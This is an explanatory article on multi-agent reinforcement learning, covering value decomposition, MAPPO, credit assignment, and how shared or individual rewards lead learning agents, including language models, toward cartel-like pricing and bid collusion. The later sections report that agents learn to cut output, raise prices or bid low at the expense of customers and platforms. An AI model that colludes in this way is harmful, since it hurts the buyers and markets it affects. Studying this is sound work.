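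Wang and colleagues prove that this form covers every joint value that satisfies IGM, given large enough networks. On the 17 StarCraft battles, QPLEX's median win rate, averaged over the battles, was at least 10 percentage points above the other methods'. However, Rashid and colleagues found that QPLEX also failed their eight-predator task, so a method that can represent the right values may still not learn them. Amato also points out that in practice the weights depend on the state rather than the agents' histories, so QPLEX no longer covers every joint value that satisfies IGM when agents see only part of the state.

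### Why different rewards break the construction

All these methods use a target with one r and one maximum over joint actions. If agents have different rewards, the designer first has to decide what r is, and the natural choice is the sum of the individual rewards. Q_tot then estimates the agents' total return, or total welfare, and each Qᵢ steers its agent towards the joint action that maximises that total.

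In the Prisoner's Dilemma, adding the two rewards together made cooperation the better choice. QMIX can represent the summed rewards exactly, with Qᵢ = 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so both agents learn to cooperate. Each agent would still get a higher reward of its own by defecting, so its best action under Q_tot is not its best reply. Firms that set prices with summed profits as r would likewise learn the prices that maximise the industry's total profit.

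Summing Q-functions predates VDN. Sunehag and colleagues cite a 2003 method by Russell and Zimdars that, unlike VDN, started from agents with their own rewards. It added up the agents' Q-functions and chose the joint action with the highest total, so it also maximised total reward.

Giving each agent its own Q_tot, trained on its own reward, does not solve the problem, because the target takes a maximum over every agent's actions. Suppose the next step is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The highest reward agent 1 can get is 0, when it defects and agent 2 cooperates, so agent 1's target would include a future value of 0. Agent 2's target would also include 0, based on the opposite outcome. But both agents would defect and get −3. Maximising over everyone's actions assumes that the other agents will choose whatever is best for the agent being trained, which is reasonable for teammates but not for rivals.

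QMIX's need for a common goal therefore comes more from the maximum over joint actions in its target than from the mixing network. Rashid and colleagues mention a version of MADDPG whose critic is factored like QMIX. Its target can use the actions its actors would take, so it doesn't need that maximum.

### MAPPO: a team reward by choice

MAPPO is the multi-agent form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a single-agent actor-critic method that limits how much one update can change the policy. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value. With a limit of 20%, if an action with probability 0.20 turned out well, raising its probability past 0.24 does not improve the training objective any further.

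Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, use the name MAPPO for PPO with a centralised critic. The critic V(s) takes in information about the whole team and returns a single number, the team's expected return. It does not take in the agents' actions. In the simplest form, all the actors learn from the same actor-critic signal,

advantage = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

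Adding agent i's own observations to the critic's input while training agent i improved results in StarCraft. The critic's estimate can then differ a little between agents, but it still predicts the same team return.

Yu and colleagues state that MAPPO operates where agents share a common reward, and they give the reason: they study only cooperative settings. Their football tasks, for example, add up the players' individual rewards and give everyone the total. This is a choice about the task. The formula contains no search over joint actions and no assumption about what the other agents want, so we can replace the single value with one per agent:

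advantageᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s).

The critic can be one network with n outputs or n separate networks. Each output learns from its own agent's returns. All of them can still take in the full state, so the critic remains centralised.

Suppose two firms earn profits of 10 and 2 in one step, with γ = 0.9. Firm 1's value estimate stays at 60, and firm 2's falls from 40 to 38.

| Critic | Reward used | Advantage for firm 1 | Advantage for firm 2 |
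|---|---|---|---|
| One value for the team | 12 | 12 + 88.2 − 100 = +0.2 | +0.2 |
| One value per firm | 10 and 2 | 10 + 54 − 60 = +4.0 | 2 + 34.2 − 40 = −3.8 |

With the team critic, both actors become slightly more likely to repeat their last action, even though the result was bad for firm 2. With separate values, firm 1 becomes more likely to repeat its action and firm 2 less likely. Switching to separate values is a small change, because the network only has to output n numbers instead of one.

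In an appendix, Yu and colleagues allow each agent its own actor and critic when team members differ. Separate critics alone do not remove the shared reward, so the rewards in the training data must differ too. The actors then no longer maximise the same return, and improving one agent's policy can make another's worse. Yu and colleagues did not test this case. All their benchmarks were cooperative, and they list competitive games as future work.

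## Why is a shared reward hard to learn from, even for a real team?

When a whole team receives one reward, that reward combines the effects of every agent's actions. Working out how much each agent contributed is the credit assignment problem. Designers can't always avoid it by giving each agent its own reward. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, which introduced COMA, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out that individual rewards are often unavailable in team tasks and often fail to encourage agents to make sacrifices for their teammates.

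### How teammates drown out an agent's own effect

Suppose ten agents each choose, with equal probability, between a helpful action worth +1 to the team and a harmful one worth −1. The shared reward is the sum. If agent 1 picks the helpful action while its teammates' choices add up to −3, everyone receives −2, and agent 1 becomes less likely to repeat an action that helped. A single trial moves an agent toward the helpful action half the time, toward the harmful one 25% of the time, and in neither direction the remaining 25%. With a hundred agents, a trial moves an agent toward the harmful action 42% of the time.

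The average update over many trials is still correct. If an agent chooses each action with probability 1/2, its update from one trial is the reward times +2 for the helpful action and times −2 for the harmful one. This update has a mean of 2 for any team size, but its standard deviation is 2√(n − 1), which is 6 for ten agents and about 20 for a hundred. The agent has to average about n − 1 trials before the standard deviation of the average falls to 2, the same size as the mean. Subtracting the team's expected return V(s), as an ordinary actor-critic method does, changes nothing, because V(s) is 0 in this game.

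### Lazy agents

Sunehag and colleagues found that a team can end up with one agent doing the work and another doing almost nothing. They call this the "lazy agent" problem and trace it to partial observability. An agent that can't see what its teammates did can't tell whose action earned the reward.

Suppose agent 1 already earns the team an average reward of 10 per episode. With practice, agent 2 could raise this to 15, but its early attempts get in agent 1's way and lower the average to 9. Agent 2 learns to idle because the team initially earns more when it does nothing.

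A lazy agent in a real team is a failure of learning, because with a shared reward, whatever raises the team's return raises the agent's own by the same amount. Better credit assignment may therefore fix the problem without changing the goal. People who split a bonus, by contrast, have an incentive to slack, because each worker bears the effort of their own work while most of the gain goes to colleagues.

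Teams of language models have the problem too. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) traces it to the training loss in multi-turn GRPO, a method that scores each attempt at a question against other attempts at the same question.

### Difference rewards

One remedy is to compare the team's reward with what it would have been if agent i had done something else:

Dᵢ = r(s, a) − r(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)),

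where cᵢ is a default action, such as standing still. The second term does not depend on what agent i did, so any action that raises Dᵢ raises the team reward by the same amount. If the default action is worth 0 in the ten-agent game, Dᵢ is just agent i's own +1 or −1. Every trial then pushes every agent the right way, however large the team.

The credits need not add up to the team reward. If two guards watch a door that one could hold, removing either guard leaves the reward unchanged, so both get 0, even though removing both would lose the door. This doesn't harm learning, because either guard could leave, but it makes Dᵢ a poor measure of how much credit each agent deserves.

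It is hard to find out what the reward would have been if one agent had taken a default action instead. A simulator can run the step again, once for each agent, but Foerster and colleagues could not replay a StarCraft battle exactly. A learned model of the reward can replace the simulator. *Distributed Critics using Counterfactual Value Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a method by Castellini and colleagues that learns the reward function, which stays fixed while the agents' policies change, instead of a Q-function. The default action still has to be chosen, and a poor choice leaves more noise in the updates.

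### COMA's counterfactual baseline

COMA needs neither the replay nor the default action. It uses its centralised critic Q(s, a) to compare the action agent i took with the average over all the actions it might have taken, while the teammates' actions stay fixed:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) × Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ)), summed over agent i's actions a′ᵢ.

Suppose agent i picks among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the critic values them at 10, 4 and 6, given what the teammates did. The baseline is 5 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 7.4, so the advantages are +2.6, −3.4 and −1.4. If a teammate's mistake had lowered all three values by 20, the baseline would also have fallen by 20, leaving the advantages unchanged.

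The baseline changes the noise but not the average direction of learning. Call it b. It depends on the state and the teammates' actions but not on aᵢ, so its average contribution to agent i's update is

Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) × ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) × b = b × ∇ Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) = b × ∇1 = 0,

because an agent's probabilities always add up to 1. Amato makes the same point in general terms: a baseline can be anything that does not depend on the agent's own action.

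VDN and QMIX also divide credit, but implicitly, by training the per-agent values through the joint one. COMA calculates it explicitly for each action.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in four StarCraft battles, with 35 training runs per method. All methods used the same shared reward, which was damage dealt minus half the damage taken, plus bonuses for kills and winning. The table gives average win rates in percent.

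| Battle | Independent critics (better of two versions) | Central V | Central Q and V | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 67 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 36 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The most informative comparison is between COMA and the method with a central Q and V, which has the same kind of critic but subtracts V(s) instead of the counterfactual baseline. COMA did better by 4 to 10 points, though the 4-point gap with three marines is within the margin of error. In the last battle, COMA did worse than a simple rule that tells units to advance and attack one enemy at a time, so good credit assignment alone was not enough to produce a good team.

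### Does the noise have to grow with the team?

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved how fast the noise can grow. They compare two ways of updating an actor, assuming in both cases that the critic's values are exact. One uses a joint critic, which takes in everybody's actions. The other uses a critic that takes in only the agent's own action. For n agents,

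variance with the joint critic − variance with the own-action critic ≤ (n − 1) × (εB)² / (1 − γ²),

where ε is the most that any one agent's action can gain or lose relative to that agent's average, and B is the largest possible size of ∇ log πᵢ. The bound grows linearly with the number of agents and with the square of ε. The ten-agent game reaches it exactly. There ε = 1, B = 2 and γ = 0, which gives 4(n − 1), the square of the standard deviation worked out above.

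The joint critic has more information but gives noisier updates, because its value estimate depends on the actions the teammates happened to take. An exact own-action critic has already averaged over the actions they might take. In practice, the own-action critic has to learn that average while the teammates are changing, and the theorem does not account for this difficulty.

With COMA's baseline, the factor n − 1 disappears, and the bound becomes (εᵢBᵢ)² / (1 − γ²), where εᵢ and Bᵢ refer to agent i alone. The remaining noise comes from the agent's own exploration and can still be large if one of its actions matters a great deal. Kuba and colleagues derive the baseline that minimises this noise. Like COMA's, it averages the critic's values, but it weights each action by its probability times the squared size of its gradient, so rare actions count for more than they do in COMA's baseline.

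In their example, an agent picks three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and their values are 2, 1 and 100. Replacing COMA's baseline of 11.7 with the optimal one, about 43.7, reduces the variance from 1,015 to 673. They added a practical version of the optimal baseline to COMA and to a multi-agent form of PPO. With PPO, it made the size of the gradient steadier on all eight tasks they tried.

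### When the reward almost never arrives

No baseline helps much if the team hardly ever earns anything. An example is the game in Proposition 1 of the MADDPG paper, the argument that the NIPS reviewer criticised: N agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 only if all of them choose 1. Let θᵢ be the probability that agent i chooses 1, and start every θᵢ at 0.5. The expected reward and its exact gradient are

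J = θ₁ × θ₂ × … × θ_N and ∂J/∂θᵢ = product of the other agents' θⱼ = 0.5ᴺ⁻¹.

For ten agents the gradient is 1/512. A single trial gives agent i the estimate

R × [aᵢ/θᵢ − (1 − aᵢ)/(1 − θᵢ)],

and at θᵢ = 0.5 the bracket is +2 if the agent chose 1 and −2 if it chose 0. Since R is 0 unless everyone chose 1, the estimate is +2 with probability 0.5ᴺ and 0 otherwise. For ten agents that is one useful trial in 1,024, and it takes about 710 trials to have an even chance of seeing one. The average, 2/1,024, matches the exact gradient. (Lowe and colleagues drop a factor of 2 in their proof and give the gradient as 0.5ᴺ, but this doesn't affect the probability.)

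The variance of the estimate falls as N grows, because nearly all the estimates are 0. But the average falls faster than the standard deviation. The two are equal for a single agent, and the average is about 3% of the standard deviation for ten agents.

The proposition as printed has a different reward, which pays 1 whenever all the agents agree, whether on 1 or on 0. Then

J = θ₁ × … × θ_N + (1 − θ₁) × … × (1 − θ_N),

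∂J/∂θᵢ = 0.5ᴺ⁻¹ − 0.5ᴺ⁻¹ = 0 at the starting point.

A trial where everyone chooses 1 pushes each θᵢ up by the same amount as a trial where everyone chooses 0 pushes it down, so the exact gradient is zero. No step can point in the direction of a zero gradient, so the stated probability would be 0 rather than 0.5ᴺ. Lowe and colleagues switch partway through the proof to a reward given only when everyone chooses 1, and the result holds for that reward.

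COMA's baseline would help only slightly here. Suppose the critic's value estimates are already exact. If everyone chose 1, each agent's advantage is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. If exactly one agent chose 0, that agent's advantage is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which pushes it towards 1, and its teammates' advantages are 0. This makes 11 in 1,024 trials useful instead of 1, but a real critic could not learn these values until the team had succeeded at least once. Foerster and colleagues found something similar in StarCraft, where the obstacle to larger teams was exploration rather than the centralised critic.

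### Mixing own and shared rewards

Individual rewards arrive more often and carry less noise, so a designer can start with them and move towards the team's reward. OpenAI did this kind of mixing for OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 with five learned heroes on a team. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the formula, with a parameter τ called "team spirit":

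rᵢ = (1 − τ) × ρᵢ + τ × (average of ρ over the five heroes),

where ρᵢ is what hero i earned itself. If one hero earns 10 and the others nothing, that hero receives 10 at τ = 0, 7.6 at τ = 0.3 and 2 at τ = 1. The total is always 10. OpenAI also subtracted the enemies' average reward from each hero's, so the heroes shared rewards only within their own team.

In a five-agent version of the ±1 game, lowering τ from 1 to 0.3 makes each agent's updates less noisy relative to their average. The standard deviation of an update is twice the average at τ = 1 and about a sixth of the average at τ = 0.3.

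When τ is below 1, the agents learn a different goal from the team's. Suppose a hero can take something worth 2 to itself that costs its teammates 3 in total. Taking it changes the hero's mixed reward by 2(1 − τ) − 0.2τ, which is positive when τ is below about 0.91. The hero then learns to take it, even though the team loses 1 overall. This is a good reason to end at τ = 1, as OpenAI ultimately aimed to do.

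According to Vanneste and colleagues, Sheikh and Bölöni combined MADDPG for the team reward with DDPG for each agent's own reward. Their method needs an environment that supplies both rewards.

### Teams of language models

Language models that work together on a problem often receive a single reward at the end, for example 1 if the final answer is correct. Credit is harder to assign in this case because COMA's baseline requires listing all the alternative actions, and nobody can do that when an action is a whole message. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists eight levels at which trainers can assign credit, from the whole team down to a single token.

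Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, replace COMA's prediction with an actual rerun. Their team has a Reasoner, which writes a plan, and an Actor, which writes the solution. Everything an agent reads is in the written record, so the program can return to any point, swap in another message and let the rest of the team finish. The method, C3, works like this for the Reasoner:

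1. The Reasoner writes two alternative plans for the same problem.
2. The Actor writes four solutions from each plan, and the program grades all eight.
3. Each plan's credit is its average reward minus the average for the other plan. If three of four solutions from plan A are correct and one of four from plan B, plan A gets +0.5 and plan B −0.5.

The experiments compared C3 with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score, and with MAPPO, whose critic predicts the value at each decision. All three started from the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and used eight runs per problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems, C3 reached 82.8%, MAGRPO 74.5% and MAPPO 69.3%, averaged over five training runs. On easier school problems, C3 and MAGRPO tied at 93.4%.

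The advantage was smaller when the models could write longer answers. C3 then improved on the starting model by an average of 2.26 points over four benchmarks, compared with 1.17 for MAPPO, with only one training run for each method.

C3's credit was also more accurate. Its ranking of alternative messages, based on four reruns each, had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 fresh reruns, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data.

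However, rerunning does not solve the problem for long chains. Chen and colleagues split the reruns for a team's first message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternative messages alike. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 with two agents and 0.01 with ten, mostly because the choice of first message made almost no difference to the final reward in the ten-agent chain.

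*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a difference reward instead. A Thinker passes its reasoning to a Solver, and the Thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the reward when the Solver answers alone. With GRPO as the optimiser, this beat a shared reward on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points across four models. Results elsewhere were mixed, and one model fell from 57.5% to 45.0% on AMC23, a small set of competition problems. The method also needed extra grading calls. Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, not of the particular message it wrote.

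*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) shows the effect of team size most clearly. Several agents answer a school mathematics problem, a router picks one answer, and only that answer earns a reward. The paper first shows why rewarding only the chosen agent is a poor fix. Suppose there are two agents, both are right, and the router picks agent 1 with probability 0.8. Agent 1 then earns 0.8 on average, although the team would do just as well without it. Agents rewarded this way learn to win selections from one another.

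Their alternative is a contribution signal, which subtracts from the shared reward an estimate of what the team would have earned without the agent. Before training, the noise in one agent's updates under this signal was 0.41 times the noise under the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. With three agents, the shared reward did as well in training as the contribution signals. With nine, the contribution signal beat the shared reward in 24 of 30 paired comparisons. At twice the shared reward's best learning rate, 4 of 10 agents trained on the shared reward got clearly worse than at the start, and none of those trained on the contribution signal did. In that test the router chose at random and the nine agents never saw one another's answers, so it measured the benefit of removing noise in a team that had nothing to coordinate.

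## What happens when competing firms are trained on a shared reward?

Firms trained on their summed profits learn to act as one firm, in effect a cartel. They produce less, charge more and earn more in total than they would as competitors. The shared reward causes this, whether or not their critics are centralised. Learners that each maximise their own profit can also end up charging more than the competitive price, so a high price does not prove that firms shared a reward.

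### A duopoly in numbers

Suppose two firms sell the same product and each decides how many units to make. Production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus the total output. If the firms make q₁ and q₂ units, firm 1's profit is

q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂).

Firm 1's best reply to firm 2 is to make (12 − q₂)/2 units. Both firms are at their best reply when each makes 4 units. The price is then 4, and each firm makes a profit of 16.

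If both firms learn from the sum of the two profits, their common reward is (q₁ + q₂) × (12 − q₁ − q₂). This is highest when they make 6 units in total. The price is then 6, and each firm earns 18 if they split the output equally.

| What the firms do | Output | Price | Profit of firm 1 / firm 2 | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own profit | 4 + 4 | 4 | 16 / 16 | 32 |
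| Both maximise the summed profit | 3 + 3 | 6 | 18 / 18 | 18 |
| Firm 1 switches to its own profit, firm 2 stays at 3 | 4.5 + 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 / 13.5 | 28.1 |

The customers' surplus is the most buyers would have paid for the units, minus what they paid. Under the shared reward, the firms together gain 4 and the customers' surplus falls by 14.

The learned policies are not a Nash equilibrium because, as the last row shows, a firm that maximises its own profit while its rival still makes 3 units earns 20.25 instead of 18. Each firm's optimality deficit, the amount it could gain by switching to its best reply, is therefore 2.25.

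The two rewards differ in one term. When firm 1 makes more, it lowers the price of every unit that firm 2 sells. The summed profit includes this loss and firm 1's own profit leaves it out:

slope of firm 1's own profit = 12 − 2q₁ − q₂,

slope of the summed profit = 12 − 2q₁ − 2q₂.

When each firm produces 4 units, the slope of a firm's own reward with respect to its output is 0 and the slope of the summed reward is −4, so an actor that learns from the sum cuts its output. At 3 units each, the slope of the summed reward is 0 and the slope of the firm's own reward is +3, so a firm trained on its own reward would expand.

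The shared reward also does not determine how the firms divide the profit. Their combined profit is still 36 if firm 1 makes all 6 units and firm 2 makes none. An idle member does not hurt a real team as long as the total stays the same, but an idle firm earns no profit.

Averaging the profits instead of adding them doesn't change the outcome, because half the sum is highest at the same outputs. Mixing own and shared rewards gives an outcome between those of using either alone. With the formula OpenAI used for its Dota 2 team and τ = 0.5, each firm's reward is 75% its own profit and 25% its rival's. In equilibrium, each firm then produces 3.6 units, the price is 4.8, and each firm earns 17.28.

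### Alibaba's bidding agents

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising*, trained the same learners on their own individual rewards and on their total reward. On Alibaba's advertising platform, software agents bid on behalf of advertisers, who each choose a goal and a budget. The agents bid for each chance to show a shopper an advertisement, called an impression. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

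An agent's reward is the predicted value of the impressions it wins. Its payments come out of its budget but not its reward, so the agents maximise the value they win within a fixed budget, not their profit. Each agent is an independent Q-learner whose network takes as input its remaining budget, the impression's value, the time left and its own bid. No value function uses another agent's information, so any difference between the two versions must come from the reward.

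In a small test with two bidders, agent 1 had 70% of the combined budget. When each agent was trained on its own reward, agent 1 bid aggressively and won most of the auctions. It won impressions worth 36 to 41 in total, depending on the size of the combined budget, and agent 2 won 16 to 21. When both agents were trained on the total reward, agent 1's winnings fell to between 33 and 38. In runs where agent 1 had 30% of the budget, training on the total reward raised its winnings from 16–22 to 20–30.

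With an ample budget, training both agents on their total reward instead of their own rewards raised the total value they won from 56–58 to 64, because impressions went to the agent that valued them more. The platform's revenue fell from 69–85 to 26–30. An agent that shares a reward loses nothing when the other wins, so both can bid low and save their budgets, which Wen and colleagues call collusion.

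Training on the total reward raised welfare in the auction but lowered it in the duopoly. The number of impressions is fixed, so the bidders can raise their total only by allocating impressions better, whereas the two firms raise theirs by producing less. The shared reward leaves customers worse off in the duopoly and the platform worse off in the auction.

### A temperature between own and total reward

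To get some of the higher welfare without losing so much revenue, Wen and colleagues divide the total reward according to the bids:

reward of agent i = αᵢ × total reward, with αᵢ = exp(bᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(bⱼ/τ),

where bᵢ is agent i's bid and τ is a temperature. Suppose two agents bid 3 and 1 for an impression and the total reward is 10. They receive 9.8 and 0.2 at τ = 0.5, 7.3 and 2.7 at τ = 2, and 5.5 and 4.5 at τ = 10. Near τ = 0 the winner takes everything, as with own rewards. At a very high τ all agents get equal shares, so they have the same goal.

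Wen and colleagues show that, in a single auction with two bidders, a higher τ makes an agent more willing to let the other win if the other values the impression more. Suppose the impression is worth 10 to agent 1 and 8 to agent 2, bids can range from 0 to 4, and agent 1 bids 0. Agent 2 can also bid 0, let agent 1 win the tie and receive half of 10. Or it can bid 4, win, and receive 8/(1 + exp(−4/τ)). Letting agent 1 win is better for agent 2 once τ reaches about 7.8. The conclusion holds, but the printed theorem has the fraction for this threshold upside down. It would give 0.13, where agent 2 would in fact get almost 8 by winning.

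Because a shared reward leads to low bids, the method also adds a bar agent for each bidder. This is another Q-learner, which sets a minimum bid for each impression.

- If the bid reaches the bar, the bidder receives its share of the reward, and the bar agent's reward is the auction payment.
- If the bid falls short, both receive 0.

A higher bar pushes bids up, but the bar agent earns nothing if the bidder does not reach the bar. The agent therefore learns to set the bar close to the most the bidder will offer. The bars exist only during training, so the auction rules stay the same.

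Alibaba has millions of advertisers, too many to train an agent for each. Wen and colleagues borrow an idea from mean-field methods, which replace many agents with their average. They group the advertisers by goal (clicks, purchases or additions to a shopping cart) and train one agent per group to choose an average bid. If an impression is worth 1.5 times the group's average to one advertiser, that advertiser bids 1.5 times the average bid, within limits. Each group's reward is the total value its members win. Advertisers in the same group therefore share a reward even in the version where each agent has its own, so the comparison is about competition between the three groups.

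The offline tests used a log of 705,140 impressions from six hours in November 2020, with nearly 400 advertisements competing for each. The table gives averages over three training runs in normalised units. MAAB is the full method, with the temperature and the bars.

| Bidders | Total value, equal budgets | Revenue, equal budgets | Total value, unequal budgets | Revenue, unequal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
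| Bids set by hand | 64.5 | 16.9 | 64.5 | 16.9 |
| Own rewards | 104.1 | 86.8 | 99.6 | 85.0 |
| Total reward | 104.3 | 66.9 | 103.0 | 52.9 |
| MAAB | 105.3 | 80.6 | 103.4 | 69.0 |

With equal budgets, training on the total reward did not raise the total value by more than the variation between runs, and it cut the platform's revenue by 23%. With unequal budgets, it raised the total value by about 3% and cut revenue by 38%. The value won by the click group, which had the largest budget, fell from 35.3 to 30.7, while the purchase group's rose from 29.2 to 35.3.

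Wen and colleagues tested the bars separately, with larger budgets. Without bars, revenue was 99.6 and total value was 104.0. A fixed low bar gave revenue of 114.3 and total value of 104.5, and a fixed high bar gave 164.9 and 99.3. Compared with no bars, the learned bars raised revenue by about a third, to 134.6, and left total value almost unchanged at 103.9.

A live test ran MAAB on 1% of Taobao's display advertising traffic for five days in early 2021. Compared with own-reward learners, MAAB raised total value by 4.6% and lowered revenue by 3.9%, and all three groups won more value. The test did not include the pure total reward, so the evidence for its large cost to the platform comes only from simulation.

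### QMIX for competing sellers

QMIX assumes that all its agents share one reward and one best joint action, so it is an odd choice for competing firms. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in Supply Chains* (Hazenberg, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares it with MADDPG, independent Q-learners and fixed pricing rules in a simulated market. Four sellers each set weekly prices for the same five products over two years. A model fitted to a British gift retailer's sales from 2009 to 2011 predicts demand.

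The description of QMIX's reward can be read in two ways. The diagram's caption refers to "a shared global reward signal" based on revenue changes, with a penalty for unstable prices. If all four sellers share that signal, they maximise joint revenue, like the firms in the duopoly. But the diagram shows a mixing network that combines the values of one seller's products, and each seller has its own replay buffer. On that reading, the team is one seller's five products, which have a common goal, and the sellers still compete.

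Hazenberg and colleagues credit QMIX with a "more balanced" form of price competition. Its results mostly fall between those of the other learners:

| Four sellers of the same type | Mean return per seller | Equality of revenue (1 = equal) | Price convergence (1 = same price) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | £22,817 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| MADDPG | £89,861 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| QMIX | £393,121 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
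| Independent Q-learners | £997,669 | 0.58 | 0.01 |

An equality score of 0.70 would result if one seller earned 3.5 times as much as each of the other three. The QMIX sellers also charged very different prices, so "balanced" means less extreme than with independent Q-learning. A cartel that charged one price and divided the market evenly would have scored near 1 on both measures.

QMIX scores 0.81 on another measure, Nash equilibrium proximity. This is 1 minus ten times the average relative price change, with a floor of 0. A cartel that never changed its price would score the maximum of 1, so it measures how steady prices are, not whether a seller could gain by changing its own price.

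Much of the extra revenue arises because demand in this market barely responds to price. A price rise of 10% lowers sales by only about 0.7%, so a seller can raise its revenue by about 9% without its rivals' help. Hazenberg and colleagues acknowledge that both the QMIX sellers and the independent learners exploited this. Since the independent learners earned 2.5 times as much as the QMIX sellers, the experiment does not show that a shared reward raised prices.

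### High prices from own profits

Firms that maximise only their own profits can have a reason to keep prices high if they meet again and again. In the duopoly, a firm that cheats on the agreed 3 units gains 2.25 once. If its rival then makes 4 units for good, the cheat earns 16 instead of 18 in every later period. The cheat loses overall if

2γ/(1 − γ) > 2.25,

which holds when the discount factor γ is above about 0.53. Making 3 units whatever the rival does is not an equilibrium, but making 3 units with this threat behind it is.

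Researchers disagree about how often learners find such policies on their own. Most use a pricing game from a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, in which two sellers set prices and customers shift gradually towards the cheaper one. In the usual version, the Nash price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. A shared reward would teach the monopoly price because it maximises the sellers' summed profit. Researchers measure profits on an index that is 0 at the Nash equilibrium and 1 at the monopoly price. On this index, a profit of 17 in the duopoly would score 0.5.

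Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the outcome depends on the algorithm. Q-learners that store their values in a table reached an index of about 0.6. Deep Q-networks reached about 0.1 and PPO about 0, over 20 runs each. The gaps were smaller in other markets. In one where sellers had limited capacity, PPO reached 0.34 and the tabular learners about 0.5.

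A new deep learner also competed against a trained tabular learner that no longer updated its values. The newcomer settled on a price of about 1.6, while the tabular learner stayed at 1.75 to 1.8. The newcomer's index rose above 1 and the tabular learner's fell to around 0, so the high prices had little protection against undercutting.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports higher prices with soft actor-critic, a deep method that sets continuous prices and keeps some randomness in its choices. Over 100 runs of 50,000 periods, two sellers reached an average index of about 0.3, with individual runs between 0.1 and 0.6. Three sellers averaged 0.25. Calvano and colleagues' tabular learners had needed about a million periods. If sellers change prices hourly, a million periods take more than a century and 50,000 take about six years, which makes Frick's result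 more relevant to real markets.

Frick reports an index above 0.8 for PPO after about 5,000 periods, whereas Deng and colleagues found about 0 after 100,000 in the same type of market. One difference between the studies is that Deng and colleagues let PPO choose from only 15 prices. They attribute the low prices of deep Q-networks to replay buffers, which mix old experience at random and so make it harder to settle on a high price. This explanation can't hold in general, because soft actor-critic also learns from a replay buffer.

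Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024), in *By Fair Means or Foul*, report even higher prices. They trained three or five sellers with PPO or deep Q-networks, rewarding each seller for its own profit. Production cost 1 per unit, and the sellers' prices were on average above the monopoly price of 1.50. Hiding competitors' prices made no significant difference, whereas Deng and colleagues' tabular learners priced close to the Nash level when they saw only their own recent prices.

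Part of Schlechtinger and colleagues' result may come from their benchmark. They vary how customers choose. In one version, the chance of picking a seller is proportional to 2 minus its price, and by the printed reward formula all 200 customers buy from someone, however high the prices are. With three sellers, the Nash price in a single round is 1.60. If two rivals charge 1.60, the third earns 40 by matching them, 38.5 at 1.50 and 38.2 at 1.70. Ordinary competition would therefore produce prices above 1.50 in this version. In the version where the cheapest seller gets all the customers, competition would drive the price down almost to cost, so high prices there are better evidence of collusion.

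### Does anyone punish a price cut?

Frick, like Calvano and colleagues, forces one trained seller to cut its price for a period and observes how the other responds. In Frick's runs, the cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests. In those cases, the rival also lowered its price, and both sellers then gradually returned to the high price. Most of the profitable cuts gained less than 1%.

The 36% is hard to interpret by itself, because the share was 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level. Near a Nash equilibrium, a firm can gain little from any price change, so a cut can be unprofitable even if no rival punishes it.

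*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) introduces a stricter test. Tran and Yu copy a running market with its history and upcoming random draws, force a price cut in one copy only, and compare the rival's next prices in the two copies. Even a seller that only maximises its current profit lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of the cut. They therefore count a response as punishment only if it is stronger than that and the cut does not raise the profit of the seller that made it. For the language models they trained, they also require that a 10% cut loses money.

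The experiments covered tabular Q-learners and language models. Most of the trained models were copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and these copies learned from their own profits against different rivals. The table shows how pairs of identical sellers behaved after training.

| Pair of sellers | Profit index | Rival's response per unit of the cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learners | 0.86 | 1.30 | No |
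| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against itself | 0.10 | 0.00 | No clear gain or loss |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copies its last price | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that often undercuts | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |
| GPT-5.2, prompted without further training | 0.27 | 1.01 | No clear gain or loss |

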